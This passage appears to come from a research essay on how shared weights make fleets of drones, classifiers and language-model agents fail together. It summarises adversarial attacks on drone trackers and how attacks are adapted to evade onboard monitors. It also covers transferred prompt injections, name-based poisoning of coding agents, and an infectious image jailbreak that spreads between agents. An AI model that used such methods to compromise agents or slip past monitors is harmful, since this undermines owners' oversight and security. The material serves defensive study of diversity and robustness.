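Tests across the four public trackers indicate how much an attacker gains from having the right weights. Fixed patterns scored 33.9 per cent on average against the tracker they were built for and 13.1 per cent against the others. Shrinking patterns scored 53.6 per cent against their own tracker but 4.0 per cent against the others. The most powerful attack is therefore also the most specific to one set of weights. Someone without the weights can sometimes bring a Mini 4 Pro within range of a net, but someone who had extracted them might be able to bring it within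 arm's reach. Nobody appears to have published an attempt to do so.

The first attack could also make the second possible. The researchers used the transferred pattern to lure a Mini 4 Pro closer and caught it with a net gun. An army that had never captured an enemy drone might get its first one this way, extract the weights, and build a stronger attack on the rest.

The experiment did not measure the replication rate, meaning the share of adversarial inputs that work on one copy and also work on another, because the researchers do not report testing several units of the same product. In ten flights, the Mini 4 Pro came within 9 metres six times and stayed farther away four times. Nothing suggests that its model weights changed between flights, so the difference must have come from something else, such as the wind or how the person held the umbrella. The attack should therefore work about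 as often on a second Mini 4 Pro with the same software, but not every time.

### Defences on board

Xie and colleagues tested three existing defences that look for signs that the tracker is wrong. PercepGuard checks whether the tracker's box moves and changes shape as a pedestrian's would. Its alarm rate was 60.7 per cent against an ordinary version of the attack, but 2.8 per cent against a version the researchers adapted to keep the box person-shaped.

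VOGUES compares the tracker's output with that of an object detection network and a pose estimation network. It did better, with an alarm rate of 88.8 per cent against the ordinary attack and 52.4 per cent against an adapted one. But a harmless umbrella also set it off 66.3 per cent of the time, so an alarm would be weak evidence of an attack. If the drone stopped approaching whenever the alarm sounded, it would still be harder to catch, but anyone with an umbrella could then stop it from following them.

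VisionGuard checks for abrupt changes in the drone's own movement. It missed the attack at every setting the researchers tried, including settings that caused false alarms during normal tracking. This test was only a simulation, with one attack and one normal flight of about 13 seconds each.

Adapting the attack to PercepGuard raised the attack's score against two of the four trackers, and adapting it to VOGUES raised the score against one. In the other cases, the score fell by at most about 10 percentage points. The attacker has to know which defence the drone uses, but a captor would find the defence on the captured drone along with the tracker. A drone that must react within a fraction of a second has to carry its checks on board, whereas Apple could keep its second matcher on a server.

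The researchers knew of no adversarial training method designed for this kind of tracker. They found one defence that cleans up each picture before the tracker uses it, but judged it too slow for a drone in flight and suited only to subtler alterations.

Measuring distance independently might help more. The drone news site DroneXL suggests that the drone should confirm what the camera shows with another sensor, such as a depth sensor, before it acts. This would address the cause of the error, since the umbrella changes the size of the box but not the real distance. Another sensor would add weight and cost, and the HoverAir X1 has no obstacle sensors.

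The researchers told DJI and HoverAir about the weakness before publishing. DroneXL asked DJI for comment, and its article reports no reply. Neither company appears to have publicly announced a fix.

### Why the whole fleet does not fall at once

To use the umbrella, an attacker has to be the person the drone is following, notice the drone, and point the umbrella at it. The drone has to keep its camera on its target, which makes the attack easier, just as German night fighters had to approach the bombers that dropped the strips. An umbrella could fool any of 1,000 drones that share the weakness, but it affects only those that can see it, so the number actually fooled depends on how many encounter one.

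Suppose a person with an umbrella captures the drone in 60 per cent of meetings, and 50 such people each meet one drone a day. They would capture about 30 drones a day, so a fleet of 1,000 would last more than a month. To attack the whole fleet in one day, the enemy would need 1,000 people, each followed by a different drone, and about 400 drones would still escape. If the outcomes were independent, the standard deviation of the number escaping would be about 15, so the owner could count on having several hundred left.

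The earlier calculation, in which identical copies all failed or all survived, assumed that every copy received the same input. Drones with cameras are unlikely to receive the same input because, as with the altered road sign, distance and light vary. But if an enemy could broadcast a false radio message that every drone accepted and decoded into the same data, those differences would no longer matter, and drones with the same memories and instructions could all fail within seconds.

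A flaw in ordinary software shows how much easier it can be to deliver an attack over a network. Vanian (2018), in *Chinese Drone Giant DJI Fixed This Major Security Vulnerability*, reported that a weakness in DJI's websites and apps could have let hackers take control of whole fleets of drones. The hackers would not have needed to stand in front of any drone. The security company Check Point told DJI about the weakness in March 2018, and DJI had fixed it by September. The weakness did not involve an adversarial input, and the report does not mention any attack that used it.

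If the input reaches the copies slowly, the owner has time to notice the losses and send out new weights, unless the copies pass the input to one another, as language-model agents can. But an enemy may not need to capture many drones. If every soldier carried a patterned umbrella or something similar, any drone that followed a soldier closely would be at risk, and the owner might have to keep the whole fleet at a distance until it had a fix.

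## Language-model agents that share weights

Language-model agents read one another's messages, so a harmful input can spread between them without further help from the attacker, whereas a person with a patterned umbrella has to meet each drone in turn. A language model is a neural network that reads text, and sometimes images, and writes a reply one word or part of a word at a time. An agent is a language model that a program supplies with instructions, a memory and tools, such as a web browser. A company can run thousands of agents on one set of weights and give each a different job.

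Language-model agents that share weights may not meet the fourth condition, that the other copies still respond as the captured one did. They are rarely given the same text, and many programs that run them add randomness to their replies.

### Chance and repeated exposure

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every word it might write next, and the program then picks one. If the program always picks the most probable word (greedy decoding), it adds no randomness. If it picks at random according to the probabilities, copies given the same harmful request have the same chance of complying, but one may comply while another refuses.

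Suppose an input succeeds in 20 per cent of runs, and the runs are independent. If 1,000 copies see it once, about 200 will fail, with a standard deviation of about 13, instead of all or none. But the attacker can try again. The chance that a copy fails at least once in n exposures is

1 − 0.8ⁿ,

which is 49 per cent for three exposures, 89 per cent for ten and 99 per cent for 21.

Randomness therefore protects the owner only in some situations. It does little for an agent that holds a password, because the attacker needs only one failure and can probably get it by repeating the input. It helps more when the attacker needs most of the fleet to fail in the same minute, since an input that works 20 per cent of the time is not good enough. The attacker can measure how often an input works by running it hundreds of times on the captured copy.

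The formula assumes that attacks fail by chance, but an attack may fail because of something in a copy's instructions or memory, in which case repeating it will help much less. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, trained a small language model to write prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. They wrote ten different injections for each of 560 test cases. Against GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, 18.3 per cent of the injections worked, and at least one of the ten worked in 45.0 per cent of the cases. If each injection had independently had an 18.3 per cent chance of working, at least one would have worked in about 87 per cent of the cases.

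The successes were evidently concentrated in certain cases. The results would look much the same if 45 per cent of the cases were open to attack, with each injection in those cases working about 41 per cent of the time, and the other 55 per cent were safe. An attacker who sees a 20 per cent success rate therefore needs to know whether each copy has a 20 per cent chance of failing on every attempt or whether a fifth of the copies always fail and the rest never do. In the second situation, exposing the same copy ten times achieves no more than exposing it once.

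### The same model in different settings

An attack on coding agents gives some idea of how much an agent's setting matters. Coding agents write software, and they often read public code as they work. In *NameTrap*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026) altered public files by changing only names, such as those of variables and functions. The files worked exactly as before, but the new names led some agents to write insecure code when they completed the files. Before the change, the agents had completed the same files ten times without writing that insecure code.

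The researchers ran one model, Gemma-4-31B, inside three agent programs, each with its own instructions and its own way of showing files to the model. The attack succeeded 75.0 per cent of the time in one program, 30.0 per cent in another and 11.8 per cent in the third. These differences overstate the effect of the programs alone, because the researchers prepared separate files for each combination of program and model.

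In a cleaner test with another model, Qwen-3.5-27B, the researchers made the request in Traditional Chinese instead of English. The success rate fell from 56.0 to 37.0 per cent in one agent program and rose from 30.8 to 36.9 per cent in another. A captor who tests an input in English could therefore badly overestimate how often it would work on copies that take their orders in Chinese, or underestimate it.

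Better instructions alone may do little to protect the copies. Chang and colleagues added a sentence telling the agent to avoid security weaknesses, and the average success rate across 30 combinations of program and model fell only from 22.3 to 19.2 per cent. The rate fell in 13 combinations, rose in 15 and stayed the same in two, so the instruction had more effect on which agents failed than on how many did.

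A captor can deal with some of this by designing an input to work in many plausible settings at once. He will know what instructions and memories the captured copy had, so he can invent variations on them and test the input against each one.

### An attack that works better on another model

An attack built on one model can work better on another. Chang and colleagues prepared files with one model and gave them to agents running a different one, testing 261 such pairings for one type of security weakness. In 171 of them, about two-thirds, the second model wrote the insecure code at least once, and in 68 it did so more often than the model used to prepare the files. One set of files succeeded 10 per cent of the time on its source model, GPT-5.4-mini, and 85 per cent of the time on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

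The researchers probably made only about 20 attempts with each model, since all the rates for that set of files are multiples of 5 per cent. They also seem to have screened the original files only against the source model, so some of the other models might have written insecure code without any attack. In a separate test with a single model, randomly chosen names led agents to write the insecure code 11.8 per cent of the time, compared with 31.1 per cent for the attacker's names. A transfer rate of 5 or 10 per cent may therefore have little to do with the attacker's skill.

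An 85 per cent rate is harder to dismiss. It means that in a mixed fleet, an attack that the captured copy resists nine times out of ten may still succeed against a different model. For identical copies in similar settings, the attack's success rate on the captured copy is the best available estimate for the rest. The attack never worked in 90 of the pairings, however, and the captor has no obvious way to tell in advance which kind of pairing he has.

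### One image, a million agents

In all the cases so far, the attacker had to deliver the input to every copy. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated agents that passed the input to one another. The agents all ran LLaVA-1.5, a small public model that reads text and images, but each had its own name, personality and collection of pictures. LLaVA-1.5 is old by now, but how the attack spreads depends more on the agents' memory and contact with one another than on which model they run.

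In each round, the program split the agents into random pairs. One agent in each pair chose a picture from its album, wrote a question about it and sent both to its partner. The partner answered and added the picture to its own album. Each album held ten pictures, and each new picture replaced the oldest. Agents also remembered their last three exchanges.

The researchers used the model's weights to alter an image so that, in almost any conversation, an agent that had it would choose it over the other pictures in its album, and both agents in the pair would then write a particular harmful sentence. To make the image work in conversations they had not seen, they built it using 512 records from a separate group of 64 agents. A captor who knew a copy's weights but not what the others were talking about would have to do the same.

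The researchers put the image in one album among 256 agents. About 90 per cent of the agents were writing the harmful sentence after 16 rounds, and about 99 per cent after 24. An attacker who fooled one agent per round would have reached an eighth of them after 32 rounds. The researchers also tried instructions written by hand, both as ordinary text and as text inside a picture. These didn't spread to any agents, so the weights made a large difference, at least in this experiment.

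### Why it spreads so fast

A short formula describes the spread. Let c be the share of agents that have the image, β the chance that an asking agent with the image passes it to a partner without it, and γ the chance that an agent loses the image in a given round. In each pair, the asking agent has the image with probability c and its partner lacks it with probability 1 − c. There are half as many pairs as agents, so the share in the next round is

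(1 − γ) · c + β · c · (1 − c) / 2.

While c is small, each round multiplies it by about 1 + β/2 − γ. If infected agents always pass the image on and never lose it, the multiplier is 1.5, so the number of infected agents grows by half each round. A fleet a thousand times larger then needs only about 17 more rounds, because 1.5¹⁷ is close to 1,000. Gu and colleagues give 14, using a smooth approximation to the same formula.

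In the researchers' largest simulation, almost all of a million agents succumbed within 27 to 31 rounds. To save computing, however, they started by giving the image to 1,024 agents, so the test did not show a single infected agent taking over the whole population. Starting from one agent would have taken at least another 17 rounds by the same arithmetic, which is still fast.

The formula also shows how to stop the spread. If β is no more than twice γ, the image dies out. Otherwise the share of agents with the image settles at

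1 − 2γ/β.

With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, for example, it settles at 75 per cent. If the owner could raise γ to 0.4, so that agents lost the image 40 per cent of the time, it would fall to zero.

Shorter memories are one way to raise γ. When agents had albums of two pictures, about 54 per cent were infected after 16 rounds, compared with 78 per cent in a matching test with albums of ten. The infection still reached 90 per cent of the agents with smaller albums, though about five rounds later, because agents that forgot the image soon met others that still had it.

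### What the simulation assumed

Random pairing favours the attacker because every agent could meet every other, and the agent asking questions always sent a picture. Many real organisations would have agents report to a few supervisors, or talk only to those working on the same task. An infection might then stay within one team, or spread even faster through a supervisor that talks to everyone. An owner cannot tell from the random-pairing results which is more likely.

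All the agents also used greedy decoding. If they had sampled words randomly, fewer might have written the harmful sentence each time. The researchers counted only exact matches, though, so some agents they counted as healthy had written something very similar.

More varied conversations slowed the attack only slightly. When the researchers told the agents to play up their personalities to vary their conversations, 81 per cent were infected after 16 rounds instead of 91 per cent. After 24 rounds the difference was only one percentage point. Variety mattered more when the researchers limited themselves to smaller alterations to the image. In some of those tests, the image kept spreading but the agents stopped writing the harmful sentence, apparently because their conversations had moved too far from the ones used to build the image. An attack that must be hard to see may therefore depend more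 on the copies having similar memories.

Gu and colleagues also tested a mix of agents, half running LLaVA-1.5 and half InstructBLIP, and almost all of both kinds succumbed. But the researchers built the image using the weights of both models, and every agent used the same separate network to choose pictures from its album. An attacker who had captured only one kind of agent would have had a harder task. The test shows that two varieties are not enough against someone who has a copy of each, which fits Schneier's earlier doubts about keeping two operating systems.

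### Spreading a cure

The uniformity of the agents can also help the defender. *Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of simulation, with 128 agents and an attacker who had white-box access to one agent but could not tamper with the others. The defender could modify only four agents.

Each of the four agents checked its own answers for harmful content. When it found some, it replaced the image that had caused it with a cure, an altered image that agents were even more likely to choose than the harmful one but that led to normal conversation. The cure then spread from agent to agent just as the attack had. In round 50, no more than about 3 per cent of the agents were infected, compared with at least 94 per cent without the cure.

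Most agents were still infected before they were cured. By round 32, between 84 and 92 per cent had been infected at some point, and at the peak between 55 and 78 per cent were infected at once. When the owner modified 16 agents instead of four, the peak fell to about 40 per cent, because one of them received the harmful image sooner. Temporary infection may be acceptable if the harm is an offensive sentence, but if an infected agent sends out a password or fires a weapon, curing it ten rounds later doesn't undo the damage.

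Wu and colleagues argue that the defender has the easier task, because a harmful image has to win the competition for an agent's attention and also make the agent misbehave, while a cure only has to win the competition. To test this, they let the attacker obtain the cure and build a new attack from it. This caused a second wave of infections, with a much lower peak than the first. But the attacker tried only one response, and all the results come from a single simulated environment in which every agent used the same model.

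The four modified agents used that same model to check their answers. It classified 84.7 per cent of the answers correctly when asked once and 89.1 per cent when asked three times. The checker read only the text of each answer, so it was not exposed to the image. Copies with identical weights can catch each other's failures if the checking copy doesn't receive the input that caused the failure.

*Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) proposes a defence in which agents run internal simulations to anticipate an infection, because earlier defences relied on a cure more contagious than the attack.

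### How many inputs does it take?

*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) measures how much safety an owner gains from using a variety of models. It counts the smallest number of distinct inputs that together defeat a chosen share of the models, then divides that count by the number of models. The result is called the systemic adversarial robustness of the pool. The success rate against each model doesn't show how much the variety helps, because six models might all fail on the same input or each need a different one.

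Suppose there are six models, A to F, and only three inputs work on any of them:

| Input | Models it defeats |
|---|---|
| First | A, B, C, D |
| Second | A, B, E |
| Third | C, D, F |

The second and third inputs together defeat all six models, so the count is 2. The first input alone is enough to defeat four, so the count for that target is 1.

By definition, the count is 1 for identical copies that always give the same reply to the same text, if they can be beaten at all, whether there are six copies or a million. This does not hold for copies that choose words at random, so the attacker must again consider success rates and repeated exposures.

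With real models nobody can list every input that works, so the researchers estimate the count step by step:

1. Search for an input that defeats as many of the remaining models as possible.
2. Remove the models it defeats.
3. Repeat until enough models have fallen.

This method can overestimate the number of inputs needed. In the example, it would start with the first input, which defeats the most models, and then need both the others to defeat E and F, for a total of 3. The search in the first step may also miss a better input. The estimates below are therefore upper limits on the true counts.

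The researchers used 100 kinds of harmful request and looked for added text that would make the models comply. They then trained every model in the pool on replies written by DeepSeek-R1, and afterwards on replies written by a Claude Opus model. Developers often train models in this way, which they call distillation, because it is a cheap way to improve a smaller model. The table gives the average number of inputs needed to defeat every model in the pool:

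| Pool | Original models | After training on DeepSeek-R1 | After training on Claude Opus as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six related models | 3.258 | 3.072 | 1.728 |
| Eight more varied models | 5.408 | 4.072 | 3.824 |

After both rounds of training, the six related models, five of them from the Qwen family, needed fewer than two inputs on average. The eight models from five developers still needed nearly four.

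A lower count could mean that the models had developed shared weaknesses or that each had become easier to beat. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues examined this in a third pool of ten small language models. Training on DeepSeek-R1's replies reduced the count needed to defeat 85 per cent of them by 15.0 per cent, while the models' individual resistance fell by 5.3 per cent. In an experiment with simple networks that read handwritten digits, the count fell with no noticeable loss of individual resistance. Shared training therefore seems to cause some of the decline by making the models more alike, but the experiments do not separate the two causes for the larger language models.

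The count also assumes that the attacker can test inputs on every model in the pool. A captor with only one of the six could not search for an input that defeats them all, and would have to hope that an attack developed on his model also worked on the others. The six models are therefore safer from him than the count suggests, unless he can download the other five from a public website.

### Different models, same mistakes

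Models can resemble each other even without a common teacher. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture were more alike, but the larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when their makers and architectures differed.

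These were ordinary mistakes, and an attacker may not be able to exploit them. Two models might both get a chemistry question wrong, yet an attacker might need quite different inputs to make each one misbehave. The 60 per cent differs from the correlation r in the earlier formula for losses across a fleet, because it leaves out questions that at least one model answered correctly. The finding is evidence that a fleet of different models may be less varied than its owner thinks, but it is weaker evidence that one attack would defeat them all.

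Sharing weights matters when an owner uses some agents to check others. *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, warns that when such agents fail together, the failure looks like agreement. If each checker misses 10 per cent of attacks, three independent checkers would all miss the same attack one time in a thousand. Three identical copies that read the same text and use greedy decoding would all miss it one time in ten, and the owner would see three reports that nothing was wrong.

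### Does the attacker need a copy?

If attacks carry over between language models as readily as some of these results suggest, capturing a copy may add little to what an attacker can already do. The attacker could develop attacks on any commercially available model and use them on the enemy's. The experiment by Yin and colleagues is good evidence for this. They could send text to the target models and read the replies, but never saw the weights or the word probabilities.

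At first their attacking model had no success at all against GPT-5.6-Terra, so it had nothing to learn from. They therefore trained it first against GPT-5-nano, a weaker model, then against GPT-5.6-Luna, and only then against GPT-5.6-Terra. Afterwards they used it, without further training, on six models it had never met:

| Target model | One injection | At least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash-0731 | 71.4 per cent | 95.4 per cent |
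| Qwen3.6-27B-SecOPD | 49.0 per cent | 87.1 per cent |
| GPT-6-Luna | 21.4 per cent | 47.3 per cent |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 14.2 per cent | 35.5 per cent |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 7.7 per cent | 22.3 per cent |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 6.6 per cent | 21.8 per cent |

Before training, the attacking model had failed completely against five of these and had almost no success against the sixth. The second model in the table is a version of Qwen that its developers trained to resist prompt injection.

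When the researchers left GPT-5.6-Luna out of the practice models, the final success rate against GPT-5.6-Terra in ten attempts fell from 45.0 per cent to 1.6 per cent. All three practice models came from OpenAI and were available to any customer. An army would not sell access to its private model, and there might be no related models for an attacker to practise on. The attacker would be in a much better position if the army had adapted a public model, which would be cheaper.

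Even where attacks transfer, access to the actual target helps. When Yin and colleagues trained their attacking model further against Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2, the share of its injections that worked rose from 14.2 to 61.9 per cent. A captor could expect roughly the same gain from black-box access alone. He would also know before attacking whether he had one of the inputs that transfer well.

The improved attack also worked on the next version, Muse-Spark-1.3, without any more training, although Meta had reported that this version was better at resisting prompt injection. It succeeded 45.4 per cent of the time, down from 61.9, and at least one of ten injections succeeded in 73.9 per cent of cases. An owner who replaces the weights after a capture should therefore test the new ones against new attacks of the same kind. Blocking the captor's existing inputs is not enough if he has also trained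 a model that can write more.

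## Giving each copy a different model

An owner can give every machine a different model from the start, instead of replacing the weights after a capture. An input that defeats the captured copy may then fail on the others. The owner could train each model separately, but a thousand machines would need a thousand times as much training as one. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make models differ that require less training, mostly working with small image classifiers.

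### Modifying one model for each buyer

Zhang and colleagues, who described the car buyer and the altered road sign, proposed that the maker train one model and then modify it for each buyer. They call the second step parameter rewriting. It needs no further training, only a secret random number for each copy that determines how the copy differs.

Their better method adds a small program to the trained model. For each possible answer, such as "stop sign", the program multiplies the image's pixels by a secret list of random numbers and adds up the results. It repeats this with several lists, then scores the answer based on how close the totals are to evenly spaced values. The copy adds each score to the original model's score for that answer and reports the answer with the highest sum.

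As an attacker gradually changes the image, the added scores rise and fall in steep ripples. Suppose a ripple rises by 0.1 over a distance of 0.01, so its slope is 10. If the original model's score has a slope of only 1, an attacker who follows the combined slope mostly follows the ripple. The ripple rarely changes the answer for an ordinary image, because the original model usually scores the right answer higher than the others by much more than 0.1. Each copy has its ripples in different places, so an alteration that exploits one copy's ripples is unlikely to work on another. Zhang and colleagues call the ripples attractors because they attract the attacker's search.

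The other method mixes the model's existing scores. In one copy, the total for "stop sign" might be its own score plus 80 per cent of the score for "no entry", while another copy adds 80 per cent of the score for "roundabout" instead. An attacker trying to lower the total for "stop sign" on the first copy works partly on lowering the score for "no entry", which does not help against the second copy. With ten possible answers, there are about 3.6 million ways to assign the added scores.

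### How many other copies fail

The researchers tested both methods on photographs of 43 types of German traffic sign. The attacker saw only his own copy's decisions, and the researchers considered about a million queries feasible. One of his attacks, HopSkipJump, is a version of the decision-only search described earlier, which starts with a large alteration and gradually shrinks it.

The initial success rate is the share of images for which the attacker managed to fool his own copy. Only some of those inputs, given by the replication rate, also fool another copy, so the expected number of failures among 1,000 others is

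1,000 × initial success rate × replication rate.

| Copies | Initial success rate | Replication rate | Expected failures among 1,000 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 99.0 per cent | 100 per cent | 990 |
| Separately trained | 99.0 per cent | 7.0 per cent | 69 |
| One model with different attractors | 96.4 per cent | 0.5 per cent | 5 |

Separate training had a replication rate of 7.0 per cent in the paper's table of results and 6.5 per cent in its abstract, which makes little difference. Mixing the scores did worse, at 19.8 per cent.

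The drawbacks of attractors are very small. Average accuracy on unaltered signs fell from 95.8 to 95.3 per cent. Each copy needed 2 extra kilobytes of storage and took 3.9 milliseconds per image instead of 3.5. Training a separate model took about 3,800 seconds, so training a thousand of them on the same processor would take 44 days.

But 5 failures in 1,000 is the best result for attractors on their own. Against GeoDA, another attack that uses only decisions, the replication rate on traffic signs was 8.4 per cent, slightly worse than the 7.8 per cent for separate training. An attacker would choose the attack that replicates best, so the owner should expect about 82 failures instead of 5. On images of animals and vehicles, attractors reduced GeoDA's replication rate from 27.0 to 9.2 per cent. Giving each copy its own attractors and a separately trained model worked best, with rates of 2.3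 per cent on the signs and 5.3 per cent on the animals and vehicles.

An average also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. A replication rate of 0.5 per cent could mean that each input fools about five of the 1,000 other copies, or that one input in 200 fools them all and the rest fool none. In the second case, a captor with two copies could build a few hundred inputs on one, test them on the other, and keep any that fooled both. Those inputs would fool the whole fleet.

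### Several captured copies

Experiments suggest that capturing a second copy doesn't help an attacker that much. Zhang, Fang and Chang followed up in *Adaptive Attractors* (2023) by modifying an attack to accept only inputs that fooled every captured copy. Its success rate against another copy rose steadily as they added captured copies, up to ten, without a sudden jump at the second.

More copies help the attacker, who can average their scores. If ten copies contain the same original model, averaging leaves its scores unchanged, but each copy's ripples count only a tenth as much. In the follow-up's test on 10,000 images, the ripples accounted for less of the change in the score when the attacker used eight copies instead of one. The researchers expect the attack's success rate to reach 100 per cent with enough copies.

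To fix this, they varied the height of the ripples. The new version adds large ripples when the original model's two leading answers are nearly tied, because the attacker has to pass through such a tie to succeed. It also adds them when the leading answer is far ahead, where they won't change the result, and adds small ones in between. The heights change as the attacker alters the image, so his search may loop without making progress. With this version, the success rate levelled off at about 15 per cent even when the attacker had forty copies. At that rate, an attacker who captured 40 machines from a fleet of 1,000 would still fool about 144 of the remaining 960.

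The new version also cut HopSkipJump's initial success rate on traffic signs from 96.4 to 40.2 per cent. The model may have had just as many weaknesses, which the attack failed to find. Abdelnabi and Fritz (2021), in *'What's in the box?!'*, point out that stronger attacks later defeated most defences that made gradients hard to follow. An attack designed for these changing ripples might do much better than 15 per cent.

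### If the captor can read the weights

Parameter rewriting is meant for copies whose weights the captor can't read because the copies run on a remote server or inside hardware that hides them. In one test with several copies, Zhang and colleagues assumed that the attacker had recovered the weights but still attacked each copy as a whole. A captor who could read the program would probably take the simpler approach of deleting the added part and attacking the original model, which every other copy also contains.

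Neither paper tested this, but the way the copies combine their scores suggests that it would work. Suppose the captor alters a picture of a stop sign until the original model scores "speed limit" 0.5 higher than any other answer. If another copy's ripples can change the gap between two answers by at most 0.2, that copy will make the same mistake. The ripples have to be too small to change a confident right answer, so they usually won't change a confident wrong one either. The version with changing heights has the same problem, because it is designed to keep the ripples just too small to overturn an answer that is far ahead, whether or not that answer is right.

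For the method that mixes scores, simple algebra gives the same result. Suppose the original model's scores add up to 1, and each answer receives 80 per cent of its partner's score. If the original model gives a wrong answer the score s, every copy gives that answer at least s. A rival answer has at most 1 − s of its own and can receive at most 0.8s from its partner. The wrong answer therefore wins on every copy if

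s > (1 − s) + 0.8s,

which is true whenever s is above about 0.83. An input that makes the original model 84 per cent sure of a wrong answer fools every copy, whichever partners the owner chose.

The owner could avoid this by training a separate original for each copy and then adding attractors. A captor who deleted the attractors would have a model that no other machine has, but the other copies would then be only as safe as separately trained ones. Under the HopSkipJump attack, expected failures would rise from about 1 to 69. Reading the weights would also let the captor use stronger attacks. With Gmail's file classifier, an attack built from the weights of one separately trained substitute worked 35 per cent of the time.

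### A few models trained to differ

Abdelnabi and Fritz assumed from the start that the attacker could read the weights of the model he had. They trained a small set of models together and proposed giving each user one of them at random. The training penalises any model that is vulnerable to attacks on another. For two models, i and j, the penalty is

max(error of i on an image altered to attack j − error of i on the original image, 0).

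They call the resulting models adversarially disjoint. They also penalised models whose gradients pointed in similar directions, much as Google's researchers did when they made the public Magika differ from Gmail's. In a set of three models trained with only the penalty on direction, each correctly classified 21 per cent of the images an attacker had altered to fool one of the others. With only the penalty on shared attacks, the figure was 85.9 per cent, and with both it was 96.2. Abdelnabi and Fritz suggest that the penalty on direction was not enough on its own because a model's error doesn't change in a straight line, so two directions at right angles can both increase it.

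Their tests used the same images of animals and vehicles. As expected, attacks defeated the captured model on nearly every image, but they mostly failed against the other models. Accuracy on ordinary images fell only slightly, from 94.1 per cent for a model trained normally to 93.5 per cent with eight models.

Suppose an owner divides 1,000 machines equally among the models in a set, and an enemy captures one machine. The results imply the following average numbers of failures when every machine sees the same altered image:

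| Models in the set | Machines with the captured model | Failures under a standard gradient attack | Failures under an attack designed to transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 333 | 361 | 359 |
| 4 | 250 | 304 | 317 |
| 5 | 200 | 249 | 265 |
| 6 | 167 | 231 | 262 |
| 7 | 143 | 219 | 268 |
| 8 | 125 | 213 | 268 |

About 60 of the machines that fail in each row would have misread the unaltered image anyway. The first few models help a great deal. Beyond five, extra models make almost no difference against the attack designed to transfer, because it becomes harder to keep the models different from one another as the set grows.

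A larger set is still useful if the enemy captures several machines. In a set of four, an attack built on three of the models left the fourth with 96.9 per cent accuracy, so the captor gained almost nothing against a model he didn't have. But he might soon have them all. If he captures machines at random from a large fleet with n equally common models, the average number of captures he needs to get every model is

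n × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n).

If each captured drone is equally likely to carry any of the models, an enemy needs on average about 8 captures to get all the models in a set of four, and about 22 for a set of eight. An army that loses hundreds of drones should assume that the enemy has every model in a set this small.

The sets stay small because each model must resist attacks on every other, and the number of pairs grows quickly. Training needs 6 penalties for three models, 56 for eight and 999,000 for a thousand. When Abdelnabi and Fritz trained five models with every pair at every step, the training became unstable and ordinary accuracy fell to 91.3 per cent. They reached eight by applying the penalties at each step to only three models, picked at random. They also tried adding a fifth model to four finished ones, but it was less accurate and less well separated. An owner who loses a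 machine therefore can't easily make one more model that differs from all the rest, and Abdelnabi and Fritz left this as an open problem.

### Replacing a leaked model

Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning*, tried to make new models one at a time. They had in mind a company that runs a single model and replaces it whenever someone steals it. The new version has to resist attacks built from all the stolen ones, even though the company has no new training data. They make versions as follows:

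1. Train an ordinary model and look at its features, the numbers by which it represents an image internally. Choose a set of features unlike those of any real class of image.
2. Take computer-generated images and alter them until the model gives them roughly those features.
3. Label these hidden images as the class that needs protection, add them to the real training data, and train a new model from scratch.
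4. Repeat this with different features to get 50 candidates. After each leak, build attacks from all the leaked versions and deploy the candidate that they fool least often.

The hidden images are unrelated to the real task, but they shift the boundaries between the new model's answers in ways the attacker can't predict. On the animals and vehicles, the candidates averaged 91.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.1 per cent for an ordinary model. Making all 50 would take about eleven hours on one graphics processor.

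The attacker in the main test had the weights of every earlier version. The table shows how often an input that fooled at least one of those versions also fooled the current one. The last column shows the results with an existing filter designed to recognise and block inputs built on leaked versions.

| Version in use | Leaked versions | Attack success | Attack success with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
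| 2 | 1 | 7 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 3 | 2 | 26 per cent | 7 per cent |
| 4 | 3 | 35 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 5 | 4 | 51 per cent | 20 per cent |
| 6 | 5 | 61 per cent | 25 per cent |
| 7 | 6 | 71 per cent | 25 per cent |
| 8 | 7 | 75 per cent | 22 per cent |

Choosing the hidden images carefully made a large difference. An earlier method picked them at random, and attacks on its versions succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time from the third version on. Careful choice slowed the decline in protection but did not stop it. A more patient attacker, who used only inputs that had fooled every earlier version, succeeded against version 8 84 per cent of the time without the filter and 28 per cent with it.

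The table covers attacks that try to pass other images off as one protected class. When Ding and colleagues protected three classes, the attacks' success rate against version 8 without the filter rose from 75 to 86 per cent. An enemy who wants to hide a tank can pass it off as many different things, so a fleet might have to protect nearly every class. The researchers warn that this could be expensive, especially for large models.

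In a fleet, all the machines would run the same version at any time, so a success rate of 7 per cent means that about 7 in every 100 of the captor's inputs would defeat the whole updated fleet. He wouldn't know which ones, but he could try a different input on each machine he met. If the inputs succeed or fail independently, he has a 52 per cent chance (1 − 0.93¹⁰) of finding one that works in ten tries, and he could then use it on every other machine.

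The owner also has to know that a version has leaked. Ding and colleagues think this is a reasonable assumption for a company, which can monitor its servers for break-ins and trace the errors that an attack causes. An army would find it harder to tell, because a missing drone may be at the bottom of the sea or in an enemy laboratory, and the captor may wait before using what he has learned. The army could change versions whenever a drone failed to return. If it lost one a week and the enemy recovered them all, it would reach version 8 in seven weeks, and most attacks built on the earlier versions would then work against it.

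Parameter rewriting might help identify which copy an attacker used. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an input built on one modified copy carries traces of that copy's attractors, so a seller who kept records could work out which buyer had made it. Similarly, an army that recovered an enemy's altered image might be able to tell which of its missing drones the enemy had studied.

### Salting a language model

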